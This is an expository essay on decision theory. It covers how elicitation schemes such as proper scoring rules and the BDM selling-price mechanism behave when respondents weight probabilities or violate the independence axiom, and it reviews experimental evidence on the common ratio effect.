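# Eliciting preferences and beliefs from agents who violate expected utility

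## What do elicitation schemes assume about the person answering?

Elicitation, in economics and decision theory, means getting people to state what they value or believe in a form that someone else can use. An experimenter may want to know the lowest price at which a person would sell a lottery ticket, and an investor may want an analyst's honest estimate of the probability that a share will rise. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have designed payment schemes to elicit such answers since the middle of the twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers use similar schemes when they train systems on human choices or reward a model for the confidence it states. Most of the schemes come with a proof that respondents do best by answering honestly. These proofs usually assume that the respondent obeys expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many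 people do not obey it, and working out what a scheme has measured in their case takes further analysis.

Experimenters pay for answers partly to make people think and partly because people can have reasons to misreport. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, cites work by Nakazono on forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The governors' forecasts tended to be close to the previous consensus and the other members' forecasts far from it, and Nakazono concluded that both groups were behaving strategically. Money does not always change the answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, paid their subjects a flat fee because, in their experience, people chose between gambles in much the same way whether or not their earnings depended on their choices. But asking for a price or a probability probably leaves more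 room for strategy than asking for a choice between two gambles.

An elicitation scheme is incentive compatible if, given stated assumptions about the respondent's preferences, answering truthfully is her best choice. Asking an owner for the lowest price she would accept and then paying her that price is not incentive compatible, because an owner who likes money gains by naming a higher figure. The schemes in serious use are incentive compatible, but only for respondents who fit their assumptions. A proof that truth is the best answer for someone who ranks gambles in one way doesn't show that it is best for someone who ranks them differently. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review the many experiments that test whether schemes with such proofs work on real people, whose preferences may be nonstandard.

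### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Its expected value is the average of the payments weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing has an expected value of 50 dollars.

Under expected utility theory, each outcome x has a utility u(x), and a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A person is risk neutral if her utility rises in proportion to money, which means she ranks lotteries by expected value alone. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, she is risk averse and would rather have a lottery's expected value for certain than the lottery itself. Her certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the lottery.

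Let u(x) be the square root of x. The even chance of 100 dollars then has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure 25 dollars also has utility 5, so her certainty equivalent is 25 dollars, half of the 50 a risk-neutral person would ask.

Schemes differ in how much they assume about the person answering. Proper scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened, assume in their basic form that she is risk neutral. Carvalho quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who granted in 1971 that this assumption was "not altogether unobjectionable" but thought it presumably tolerable for moderate sums. A designer who knows the forecaster's utility function can adjust the payments to offset its curvature, and then needs to assume only that she maximizes expected utility. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018), which studies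 how to pay people who face many tasks, makes a weaker assumption, that a person prefers one set of payments to another when it is better for her however the random draws fall. Whether people satisfy this assumption depends on how they treat one gamble nested inside another.

### Independence, and the two properties inside it

Unlike its rivals, expected utility is linear in probabilities, so raising the chance of a prize by one percentage point adds the same amount of value whatever the starting chance. This linearity comes from the independence axiom. Under the axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B keeps that preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery C in the same proportion. That is, they prefer αA + (1 − α)C to αB + (1 − α)C for every C and every α above 0 and up to 1. Expected utility follows from independence together with a complete and consistent ranking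 of lotteries and a continuity condition (tiny changes in probabilities never cause jumps in preference).

In the usual argument for independence, a person prefers A to B, and a coin decides whether she receives C or whichever of A and B she has picked. Her pick matters only if she doesn't receive C, so she should pick A.

The argument is good, but it describes a two-step process, while the axiom is about lotteries that resolve in one step. In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, Segal (1990) models both steps explicitly using compound lotteries, which have further lotteries among their outcomes. He considers two separate properties that a person's preferences over compound lotteries may have.

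- **Reduction.** She treats a compound lottery as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. She multiplies the chances along each branch, adds up, and ignores the staging.
- **Compound independence.** Replacing one branch of a compound lottery by a preferred lottery always improves the whole. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, put it formally: if two compound lotteries agree in every branch but one, her ranking of the two wholes matches her ranking of the branches that differ.

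If reduction holds, compound independence is equivalent to the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. By compound independence, she prefers the compound lottery "A with chance α, otherwise C" to "B with chance α, otherwise C". By reduction, she is indifferent between each compound lottery and its one-stage mixture, so she prefers the one-stage mixture with A, as independence requires. Conversely, if she satisfies independence, she prefers the one-stage mixture with A, and by reduction she also prefers the compound lottery with A, as compound independence requires. So anyone who violates independence must violate reduction, compound independence, or both.

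A two-stage lottery illustrates both properties. If a first coin toss lands heads, the person receives 100 immediately. If it lands tails, they receive a ticket for a second toss, which pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails.

A person who reduces sees a 75% chance of 100 dollars. With square-root utility, that is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, the utility of 56.25 dollars. A person who relies on compound independence first replaces the ticket with its certainty equivalent, the 25 dollars she considers equally good. She then faces an even chance of 100 or 25 dollars, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, again the utility of 56.25 dollars. The two methods always give the same value for an expected utility maximiser, so textbooks can ignore the difference.

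Segal also shows that either property alone is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. Someone with an odd ranking of one-stage lotteries can extend it to two-stage lotteries by multiplying probabilities, which satisfies reduction. Or she can replace each branch with its certainty equivalent, which satisfies compound independence. Dekel and colleagues note that if her ranking is continuous and she always prefers more money, this second method gives the only continuous extension that satisfies compound independence and preserves her preference for more money. Both extensions leave her one-stage choices unchanged, so an observer who has seen only those choices, however many, cannot tell which property she keeps.

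Doubts about reduction go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms founded the modern theory. Dekel and colleagues quote them as saying that this rule for combining chances was probably the most critical one. The two thought that weakening it might make room for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling", though the mathematics looked hard. Without reduction, the order of the draws matters. In a game, a player who pictures her own coin toss as coming before her opponent's move faces a different compound lottery from one who pictures it coming after, although the overall odds are identical. Dekel and colleagues prove that when both players have compound independence, an equilibrium always exists if both picture their own toss first, but may not exist if they picture it second. An experimenter faces the same issue when deciding whether to draw a random number before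 or after the event a subject is betting on.

### Weighting probabilities by rank

We need a specific model of how a person who violates independence chooses before we can say what a scheme elicits from her. The usual model is rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin (1982) introduced in *A theory of anticipated utility*. His axioms needed a small repair, which Quiggin and Wakker (1994) made in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*.

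The theory keeps a utility function and adds a weighting function w, which increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weighting function applies to the probability of doing at least so well. Take two outcomes, x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise. The lottery is worth

w(p) u(x) + [1 − w(p)] u(y).

With three outcomes x, y and z, from best to worst, and probabilities p, q and r, it is worth

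w(p) u(x) + [w(p + q) − w(p)] u(y) + [1 − w(p + q)] u(z).

Each bracket is a decision weight. The middle outcome's weight is the weighted chance of getting y or better, minus the weighted chance of getting something strictly better than y. The same rule applies to longer lists of outcomes, and if w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Wakker argues in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that replacing every probability p directly by w(p), instead of using ranks to compute decision weights, looks natural at first but is questionable. Suppose that w(0.1) = 0.186, so that a 10% chance gets almost double weight, and that utility equals money. A lottery pays 91, 92 and so on up to 100, each with a 10% chance. Under direct replacement, its value is 0.186 × 955, or about 178, far above its best prize. A person who chose by that rule would turn down a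 sure 100 for a gamble that can never pay more. Rank-based decision weights always add up to 1, so the lottery's value stays between 91 and 100.

Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory extends the idea to losses. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. One function weights gains, starting from the best outcome and working down, and another weights losses, starting from the worst and working up. Plain rank-dependent utility has only one function, so someone who gives a weight below one half to an even chance of winning would have to give a weight above one half to an even chance of losing. All 25 of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects instead gave even chances a weight below one half for both gains and losses. Losses also count for more than equal gains. To accept an even gamble that could lose them $100, the median subject wanted a possible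 gain of $202. The examples below involve only gains, for which the plain theory is enough.

### Two example agents

Two imaginary people will serve as test cases throughout. For both, utility equals money, so anything unusual about their choices comes from the weighting function.

The inverse-S agent has

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

Tversky and Kahneman proposed this form. They had graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and series of sure amounts, and the median estimate for gains was 0.61. The curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Raising a probability from 0% to 10% adds 0.186 to its decision weight, raising it from 30% to 40% adds 0.052, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.288.

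The pessimistic agent weights probabilities by w(p) = p squared, so she gives the better of two outcomes less weight than its probability and the worse one more. Few real people weight probabilities this way, but her choices can be calculated exactly.

With utility equal to money, either agent's certainty equivalent for a chance p of 100 dollars is just 100 × w(p).

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Median in Tversky and Kahneman | Inverse-S agent | Pessimistic agent |
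| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 14 | 13.2 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | 29.1 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 36 | 42.1 | 25 |
| 75% | 75 | 52 | 56.8 | 56.25 |
| 95% | 95 | 78 | 79.3 | 90.25 |

The inverse-S agent's figures are somewhat higher than the real medians in the middle rows because her utility is set equal to money. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated a slight curvature, with value growing as the 0.88th power of the gain. Including this curvature would lower her figure for the even chance from 42 to about 37.

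The pessimistic agent values the even chance at 25 and the 75% chance at 56.25, exactly as the expected utility maximiser with square-root utility does. Ranking single-prize lotteries by p² × x gives the same order as ranking them by p × √x, so we can't distinguish the two people by their choices among such lotteries.

The two-coin lottery can distinguish reduction from compound independence. If the pessimistic agent reduces, she sees a 75% chance of 100 and values it at 56.25. If she has compound independence, she replaces the ticket by 25 and faces an even chance of 100 or 25, worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75. Suppose she is then offered 30 dollars in place of the ticket. On its own, the ticket is worth only 25 to her, so she prefers the 30. Inside the larger gamble, the swap gives an even chance of 100 or 30, worth 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. She accepts if she has compound independence, since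 47.5 is more than 43.75, but refuses if she reduces, since it is less than 56.25. Her tastes over simple lotteries and the offer are the same in both cases, so her answer depends only on which property she has kept.

### Two choices that no utility function can produce

The best-known violation of independence for single-prize lotteries is the common ratio effect. People prefer a sure gain to a larger gain that is likely but not certain, but they reverse their preference when both probabilities shrink by the same factor.

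1. 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000.
2. A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000.

The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. For the inverse-S agent, w(0.8) = 0.607, so the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,430 and she takes the sure 3,000. In the second pair, w(0.25) = 0.291 and w(0.2) = 0.261, so the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 870 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,040. She therefore switches to the larger prize.

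No expected utility maximiser can do this, whatever her attitude to risk. Taking the sure 3,000 means

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000) + 0.2 u(0).

Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 means

0.2 u(4,000) + 0.8 u(0) > 0.25 u(3,000) + 0.75 u(0).

Subtracting 0.75 u(0) from both sides of the second inequality and multiplying by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) + 0.2 u(0) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of u, so no amount of risk aversion can reconcile these choices with expected utility.

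The choice depends on how much of the weight remains when the probability falls by a fifth. Either agent prefers the larger prize only if she keeps more than three quarters of the weight, because 3,000 is three quarters of 4,000. The inverse-S agent keeps 61% when the probability falls from certainty to 80%, and 90% when it falls from 25% to 20%, so she takes the 3,000 in the first case and the 4,000 in the second. The pessimistic agent keeps 64% in both cases, since squaring keeps equal ratios equal, and she takes the 3,000 both times. She violates independence only when a single gamble offers more than one prize.

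Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that researchers dispute how often real people show the effect. For elicitation, it matters just as much how an agent who shows the effect evaluates a staged version of the choice. Suppose the inverse-S agent chooses in advance between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000, but has only a 25% chance of reaching the stage where she receives what she chose. The overall odds are the same as in the second pair. If she reduces the two stages to these overall odds, she picks the gamble, as before. If her preferences satisfy compound independence, she replaces the gamble with its certainty equivalent of 2,430 and picks the 3,000.

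Payment schemes usually have this staged form. A draw decides which question counts or what price the buyer offers, and the respondent's answer determines what she holds after the draw. A staged scheme that records the true preference of an agent who satisfies compound independence can record the opposite of the true preference for an agent who reduces compound lotteries. Karni and Safra (1987) proved in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* that the design used in many pricing experiments finds certainty equivalents if and only if the respondent maximises expected utility.

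Segal read the experiments of his day as favouring compound independence over reduction as a description of how people choose. Shechter's data in *Deconstructing the Allais Paradox* (2020) support this reading. Failures of reduction are considerably more serious than failures of independence, whether people choose between gambles or price them. However, *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* reports violations of reduction among subjects who make many choices and are paid for one at random, but infers none among subjects who make a single choice. The payment scheme used to test for reduction may therefore have caused the failures.

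## How strong is the evidence that people violate expected utility?

Much of the evidence against expected utility comes from pairs of choices like the one between 3,000 and a chance of 4,000. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann reanalysed 39 articles with 143 experimental designs and 14,909 pairs of choices. For each design, they compared how many people chose the safer option at the original odds and the riskier one at scaled-down odds (the common ratio pattern) with how many did the opposite (the reverse pattern). The common ratio pattern was clearly more frequent in 59% of designs, the reverse pattern was clearly more frequent in just over 10%, and the remaining 30% showed no clear difference. Since 2024, economists have argued about whether such counts reflect people's preferences or only their mistakes.

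### How errors can imitate the effect

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, even within a few minutes, so a test of expected utility has to allow for error. For an expected utility maximiser with square-root utility, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 50.6, a difference of about 4.2. Dividing both probabilities by four shrinks the difference to about 1.0, but she still prefers the option that pays 3,000.

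Now suppose she misjudges each comparison by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. She still takes the safer option 85% of the time at full odds, but only 60% at scaled-down odds, where the difference between the options is smaller and her errors are just as large. If her errors are independent, she shows the common ratio pattern in 34% of pairs and the reverse pattern in 9%. An experimenter who tested a few hundred people like her would report a strong common ratio effect.

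With other amounts, the bias is in the opposite direction. If the sure amount is 2,000, she prefers the gamble by 5.9 at full odds and by 1.5 at scaled-down odds. She then takes the safer option by mistake 7% of the time at full odds and 36% of the time at scaled-down odds, so she shows the reverse pattern 33% of the time and the common ratio pattern 5% of the time.

Loomes made this argument in 2005, and *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) built a new test around it. But the argument depends on where the error enters. In the example, the error is added to the value of the whole lottery and stays the same size when the probabilities shrink. In a random expected utility model, her utility for each prize fluctuates instead, and she always multiplies it by the correct probability. Dividing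 the probabilities by four then shrinks the error along with the difference in expected utility, so she takes the safer option equally often at both odds.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid think random expected utility is the right way to add noise to the theory. If the error attaches to the lottery instead, a person's ranking at any given moment almost certainly violates independence, and she may even pick a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative. That is a good reason to hesitate before calling her an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't tell us what errors people make. Some evidence on that comes from *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which found that noise affected choices more at scaled-down odds than at full odds, as the bias requires.

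### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In their 2024 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues gave 900 online participants paired valuation tasks. In one task, participants stated the sure amount that was as good as a lottery paying $30 with probability p. In the other, both probabilities were multiplied by a common ratio r, and participants stated the amount that, received with probability r, was as good as $30 with probability rp. An expected utility maximiser gives the same amount in both tasks because r cancels. Someone with a genuine common ratio preference gives a larger amount in the second task. If errors add a random amount with an average of zero to each answer, they don't bias the average difference between the two answers.

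An appendix to the 2022 draft by McGranaghan and colleagues lists the average answers, in dollars, of the 298 people whose common ratio was 0.2. The last column shows the gap implied by a probability weighting model that the researchers fitted to the answers at full odds.

| Chance of $30 | Expected value | Amount named at full odds | Amount named at scaled-down odds | Gap | Gap implied by weighting |
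| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 8.86 | 7.31 | −1.55 | 4.76 |
| 20% | 6 | 10.75 | 9.46 | −1.29 | 6.40 |
| 50% | 15 | 15.95 | 15.99 | 0.04 | 8.54 |
| 80% | 24 | 19.54 | 20.55 | 1.00 | 7.84 |
| 90% | 27 | 22.78 | 21.31 | −1.47 | 6.36 |

At full odds, these participants priced gambles much like the inverse-S agent. They priced a 10% chance at almost three times its expected value and a 90% chance well below its expected value. But the inverse-S agent would name about $18 for the 80% chance at full odds and about $27 at scaled-down odds, whereas the participants' answers barely changed.

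The researchers tested 15 combinations of p and r. They also counted how many people named the larger amount in each task. By that count, one combination showed a statistically significant common ratio preference and six showed a significant reverse preference. They concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. These results don't support expected utility either, because it predicts no gap in either direction and chance would produce far fewer than seven significant results out of 15.

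### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can bias valuations as well. For the person with square-root utility, an 80% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 4.38, so it is worth 4.38 squared, or $19.20, for certain. If she errs by half a unit of utility, up or down with equal chance, she names $23.83 or $15.07, which averages $19.45. When both probabilities are divided by four, she compares a 20% chance of $30 with a 25% chance of the amount she names, and an error of the same size has four times the effect on that amount. She then names $40.73 or $5.67, which averages $23.20. On average, she appears to have a common ratio preference worth almost four dollars.

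Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that for gambles with a better than even chance of winning, an expected utility maximiser can produce any pair of average valuations, given suitable utility curvature and noise. Counting how many people named a larger amount in one task than in the other doesn't fully solve the problem, because the count can also be misleading if a person's errors in the two tasks are related in certain ways.

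It is less clear how far this undermines the 2024 result. Economists usually assume that people are risk averse and that errors in utility are equally large in both tasks. Under those assumptions, as McGranaghan and colleagues noted in their appendix, the bias in average valuations makes the common ratio effect more likely to appear, so it can't explain why they didn't find one. Noise could explain the missing effect only under less familiar assumptions about noise or utility.

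The test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend compares the majority choice in each of two paired problems. If most choices go to the safer option at full odds, most should also go to it at scaled-down odds, and a switch in the majority counts as a violation. Under both noise models described above, and several others, errors can move one person's choice frequencies toward one half but not past it. The person with square-root utility passes because 85% and 60% are both majorities. By this test, 41% of the 143 older designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the choice data from the 2024 experiment, both figures are 10%.

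Most experiments, however, observe many people who each choose once. McGranaghan and colleagues describe a group in which two thirds prefer the safer option at both full and scaled-down odds, and one third prefer the riskier option at both. Suppose that the first group never errs at full odds but chooses at random at scaled-down odds, while the second group never errs. Then the safer option gets 67% of choices at full odds and 33% at scaled-down odds, so the majority choice switches even though everyone's underlying preference stays the same.

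The lenient criterion excuses every result that some such crowd could produce, so it will hardly ever detect a violation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on agents who weight probabilities and also make errors. The lenient criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of them, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727. I expect most of the 41% to be real violations, but choice frequencies alone can't rule out the mixed crowd. To do that, researchers need to separate each person's preferences from noise. *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* takes this approach and finds individuals whose preferences show the effect after allowing for noise.

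### The effect depends on where experimenters look

A third of the 143 designs use the same probabilities as the example in the previous section. In a reanalysis, McGranaghan and colleagues subtracted the share of people with the reverse pattern from the share with the common ratio pattern. The difference averaged 30 percentage points in experiments with the classic numbers and 19 points in other experiments. Lowering the common ratio by 0.1 was associated with an increase of about 6 points in this difference. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found the effect more often when the middle prize was close to the highest one, and when the stakes were large but hypothetical. They found it less often when experimenters presented the options as frequencies or as compound lotteries, which many payment schemes create.

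In the 2024 experiment, changing the sure amount alone made a large difference. Participants chose between an 80% chance of $30 and a smaller sure amount, and between the same prizes with both probabilities multiplied by 0.2. When the sure amount was $20, 39% showed the common ratio pattern and 15% showed the reverse. When it was $8, only 9% showed the pattern and 13% showed the reverse. Almost everyone preferred the $30 gamble to the $8 option in both choices, so few genuine reversals were possible.

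Echenique and Tserenjigmid make a similar point with a simulated agent who weights probabilities and never errs. The agent showed the common ratio effect in only 10.5% of the 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities they tested. In all of those, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. So an experiment with widely scattered parameters might find the effect only a tenth of the time even if everyone weighted probabilities. But badly placed parameters can't explain why the reverse effect is as common as the standard one in the 2024 data, because the simulated agent never showed the reverse effect.

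In their 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people. This time they found the common ratio effect in both choices and valuations when the common ratio was small, but not when it was 0.5 or 0.8. They also tested Allais's other example, the common consequence effect, in which people choose between a sure million and a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing the 89% chance of a million with nothing in both options leaves a choice between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Under expected utility, this change can't affect anyone's preference, yet many people switch to the chance of five million. In the 2026 data, this switch appeared near Allais's own numbers, and the opposite switch appeared for gambles with lower chances of winning.

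Both sides therefore find violations near the classic parameters, but it is unclear how far beyond them the violations extend. The 2026 results also count against the usual form of rank-dependent utility, with an inverse-S weighting function, because it predicts both effects for every combination of probabilities tested. The inverse-S agent therefore only roughly approximates real respondents.

### Do people prefer this, or are they confused?

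Even where probability weighting shows up reliably, it may come from errors in valuation rather than from preferences. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked subjects to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror pays $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value. Subjects still valued mirrors as if they were weighting probabilities, often as strongly as with lotteries. The people who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show the same pattern with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists attribute to risk preferences comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

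*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the subjects made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and these subjects drove the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. They also chose plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as subjects in earlier studies. Oprea replied that his findings hold on average even among the quarter who made no mistakes, and that his critics missed this by relying on medians. The medians do not reflect a tail of subjects whose errors with mirrors lean in the direction that probability weighting would predict.

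People price lotteries as if they weighted probabilities, whoever is right about the mirrors. A person who undervalues a 90% chance because she finds it hard to think about will state the same low price as someone who dislikes the remaining risk. The cause matters more when we want to predict her answer in a new format, because confusion should fade as the task gets easier, while a dislike of risk should not. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) go further than Oprea. They model bidders who adapt as well as they can to their own imprecise thinking, and they attribute every departure from risk-neutral bidding to that adaptation.

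Researchers don't yet agree on how to tell the two causes apart. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of spotting mistaken choices under risk: testing for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same behaviour appears in a related task with a correct answer. The methods flagged different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for which risk preferences were legitimate.

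### What an elicitor can assume

Someone designing a payment scheme can't safely assume that respondents maximise expected utility, or that they all depart from it in the same way. In their 2026 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues sorted people by how they responded to three changes that expected utility treats as irrelevant. The most common of the 27 possible patterns accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers estimated that about half of the variation in stated amounts came from real differences in preference and the rest from noise. When people answered the same valuation question twice, the correlation between their answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.73 across questions.

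Estimates also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In 2024, the same participants answered a second set of questions in which they named the large prize instead of the smaller amount. In theory, both versions measure the same common ratio preference, but the two measures correlated weakly, at 0.3 or less in nearly every case. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) also found that responses to the common ratio problem differed systematically between choosing, pricing and rating. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) found that people's choices became more or less noisy as the costs and benefits of thinking changed. In an earlier version of that paper, ignoring this noise in a complex but popular task distorted the median person's estimated risk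 aversion by 50%.

A weighting function estimated from one kind of question may therefore predict answers to another kind badly. Across the 15 combinations in the 2024 experiment, the functions fitted to sure amounts implied average gaps between $3.15 and $8.63, but the observed gaps ranged from −$2.05 to $1.00.

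## Does a selling price reveal what a lottery is worth to someone?

Economists usually measure how much someone values a lottery with the BDM mechanism, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) proposed in *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method*. It works like an auction in which the lottery's owner faces a single bidder who bids at random.

1. The experimenter gives her a lottery, say an even chance of $100 or nothing.
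2. She states the lowest price at which she would sell it.
3. A random device draws an offer, say any amount from $0 to $100 with equal likelihood.
4. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells and receives the full offer. Otherwise she keeps the lottery and plays it out.

Her price determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives if she does. Asking for more than the lottery is worth to her can't raise the offer, so she only risks missing a sale she would have liked.

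### Why the true value is the best price under expected utility

Suppose her certainty equivalent is $25. If she states $35, the result differs only when the offer is at least $25 but below $35. She then keeps the lottery, when selling would have given her an amount at least as good. If she states $15, the result differs only when the offer is at least $15 but below $25, and she then sells for less than the lottery is worth to her. So she can't do better than stating $25, and the same argument works for any lottery and any range of offers.

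Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, give this proof and point out that it uses the independence axiom. The proof compares selling the lottery with keeping it one offer at a time, but the owner has to state her price before she sees the offer, so she is choosing between large gambles that cover every possible offer. Independence implies that improving what she gets at some offers, while leaving the rest alone, improves the whole gamble. The proof doesn't need risk neutrality, so an expected utility maximiser with square-root utility truthfully states $25 for the even chance of $100. According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, the reliance on independence apparently went unnoticed for over a decade.

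### The price that the pessimistic agent states

Karni and Safra analysed the scheme as a compound lottery. If the owner's price is a fraction s of $100, she keeps the lottery with probability s and otherwise sells it for an amount spread evenly between her price and $100. If she reduces compound lotteries, she treats this as a simple lottery with a chance s/2 of nothing, a chance s/2 of $100, and a chance 1 − s of an amount between her price and $100.

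The pessimistic agent, who squares probabilities, values the even chance at $25. To find her best price, take each dollar from the first to the hundredth, square her chance of receiving at least that much, and add up the results. (With utility equal to money, this is the rank-dependent formula rearranged.) For amounts up to her price, the chance is 1 − s/2. For a higher amount, written as a fraction t of $100, it is 1 − t + s/2. As a fraction of $100, the scheme is therefore worth

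V(s) = s(1 − s/2)² + ∫ (1 − t + s/2)² dt, with t running from s to 1,

which simplifies to

V(s) = 1/3 + s/2 − 3s²/4 + s³/6.

If she never sells, s = 1 and the formula gives 0.25, which is the value of the lottery itself, as it should be. The slope of V is 1/2 − 3s/2 + s²/2, which is zero when

s² − 3s + 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The slope is positive below it and negative above it, so her best stated price is $38.20, even though the lottery is worth $25 to her. The whole scheme is worth $42.42 to her at that price and $41.41 if she truthfully states $25.

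When she raises her price slightly, she keeps the lottery in a few cases where she would otherwise have sold it for a sure amount. In half of those cases she wins $100, which is more than any of the offers between her price and $100. Those offers rank in the middle of the large gamble's outcomes, where a pessimist gives extra probability more weight than at the top. She therefore gives a win more weight within the scheme than when she considers the lottery on its own.

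The expected utility maximiser with square-root utility, who ranks single-prize lotteries in the same order, still states $25.

The same method gives the best price for any chance p of $100 and any smooth weighting function w. At the best price,

p [w(1 − s + ps) − w(ps)] = (1 − p) s w′(1 − s + ps),

where w′ is the slope of w. The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger chance of winning $100, and the right side is the cost of a slightly larger chance of ending with nothing. If w(p) = p, the solution is s = p, the expected value. The table gives the solutions for both example agents, in dollars.

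| Chance of $100 | Pessimistic agent: true value | Pessimistic agent: stated price | Inverse-S agent: true value | Inverse-S agent: stated price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| 90% | 81.0 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 86.5 |

The inverse-S agent's asking price is close to her true value for the even chance but far from it for the other two. If she asked her true value of $18.60 for the 10% chance, she would end up with nothing about 17% of the time, and she overweights a small chance of the worst outcome. The 10% chance also appeals to her much less inside the scheme, because she might receive a high offer anyway. So she asks for very little and sells almost every time.

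### What Karni and Safra proved

Karni and Safra's theorem covers everyone whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, who prefers better chances of more money, and who reduces compound lotteries. This class includes people who weight probabilities by rank and people whose preferences fit one of several other alternatives to expected utility. Karni and Safra proved that, within this class, the BDM mechanism elicits certainty equivalents if and only if preferences are linear in the probabilities, which means that the person maximises expected utility.

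The proof above establishes the "if" part. For the "only if" part, suppose an owner states her true value. At that price she must be indifferent between the lottery and its certainty equivalent, both on their own and when one replaces the other in a small part of a much larger gamble. Requiring this for every lottery amounts to requiring independence.

The theorem implies that anyone in the class who violates independence will misstate the value of some lottery, though not necessarily of every lottery. As Loomes and colleagues explain, her prices will also order some pair of lotteries differently from her preferences. The theorem doesn't determine the size or direction of the error, and in the table both vary with the agent and the lottery. Changing the format may not help much, because Karni and Safra found that a more general class of experiments could also produce prices that contradict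 preferences.

### An owner who does not reduce

If the pessimistic agent satisfies compound independence instead of reduction, however, her selling price does reveal what the lottery is worth to her. Suppose she treats each possible offer as a separate branch of the compound lottery. In the branch where the offer is $30, replacing a lottery worth $25 to her with $30 improves the whole compound lottery. In the branch where the offer is $20, she is better off with the lottery. She therefore wants to sell exactly when the offer is at least $25, which she can do by stating $25. This is the original proof with compound independence in place of the independence axiom, and it works however she weights probabilities.

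The owner's best stated price depends on how she divides the draw into stages. Segal (1988), in *Does the Preference Reversal Phenomenon Necessarily Contradict the Independence Axiom?*, suggested that she may think first about whether she will sell and then about how much she will get. The sale then becomes a single branch containing a lottery over all the acceptable offers, and she replaces this lottery with its certainty equivalent. A higher stated price makes the sale branch better but less likely, so she can no longer consider each offer separately. For the inverse-S agent, the even chance of $100 is still worth $42, but her best stated price is now about $65.

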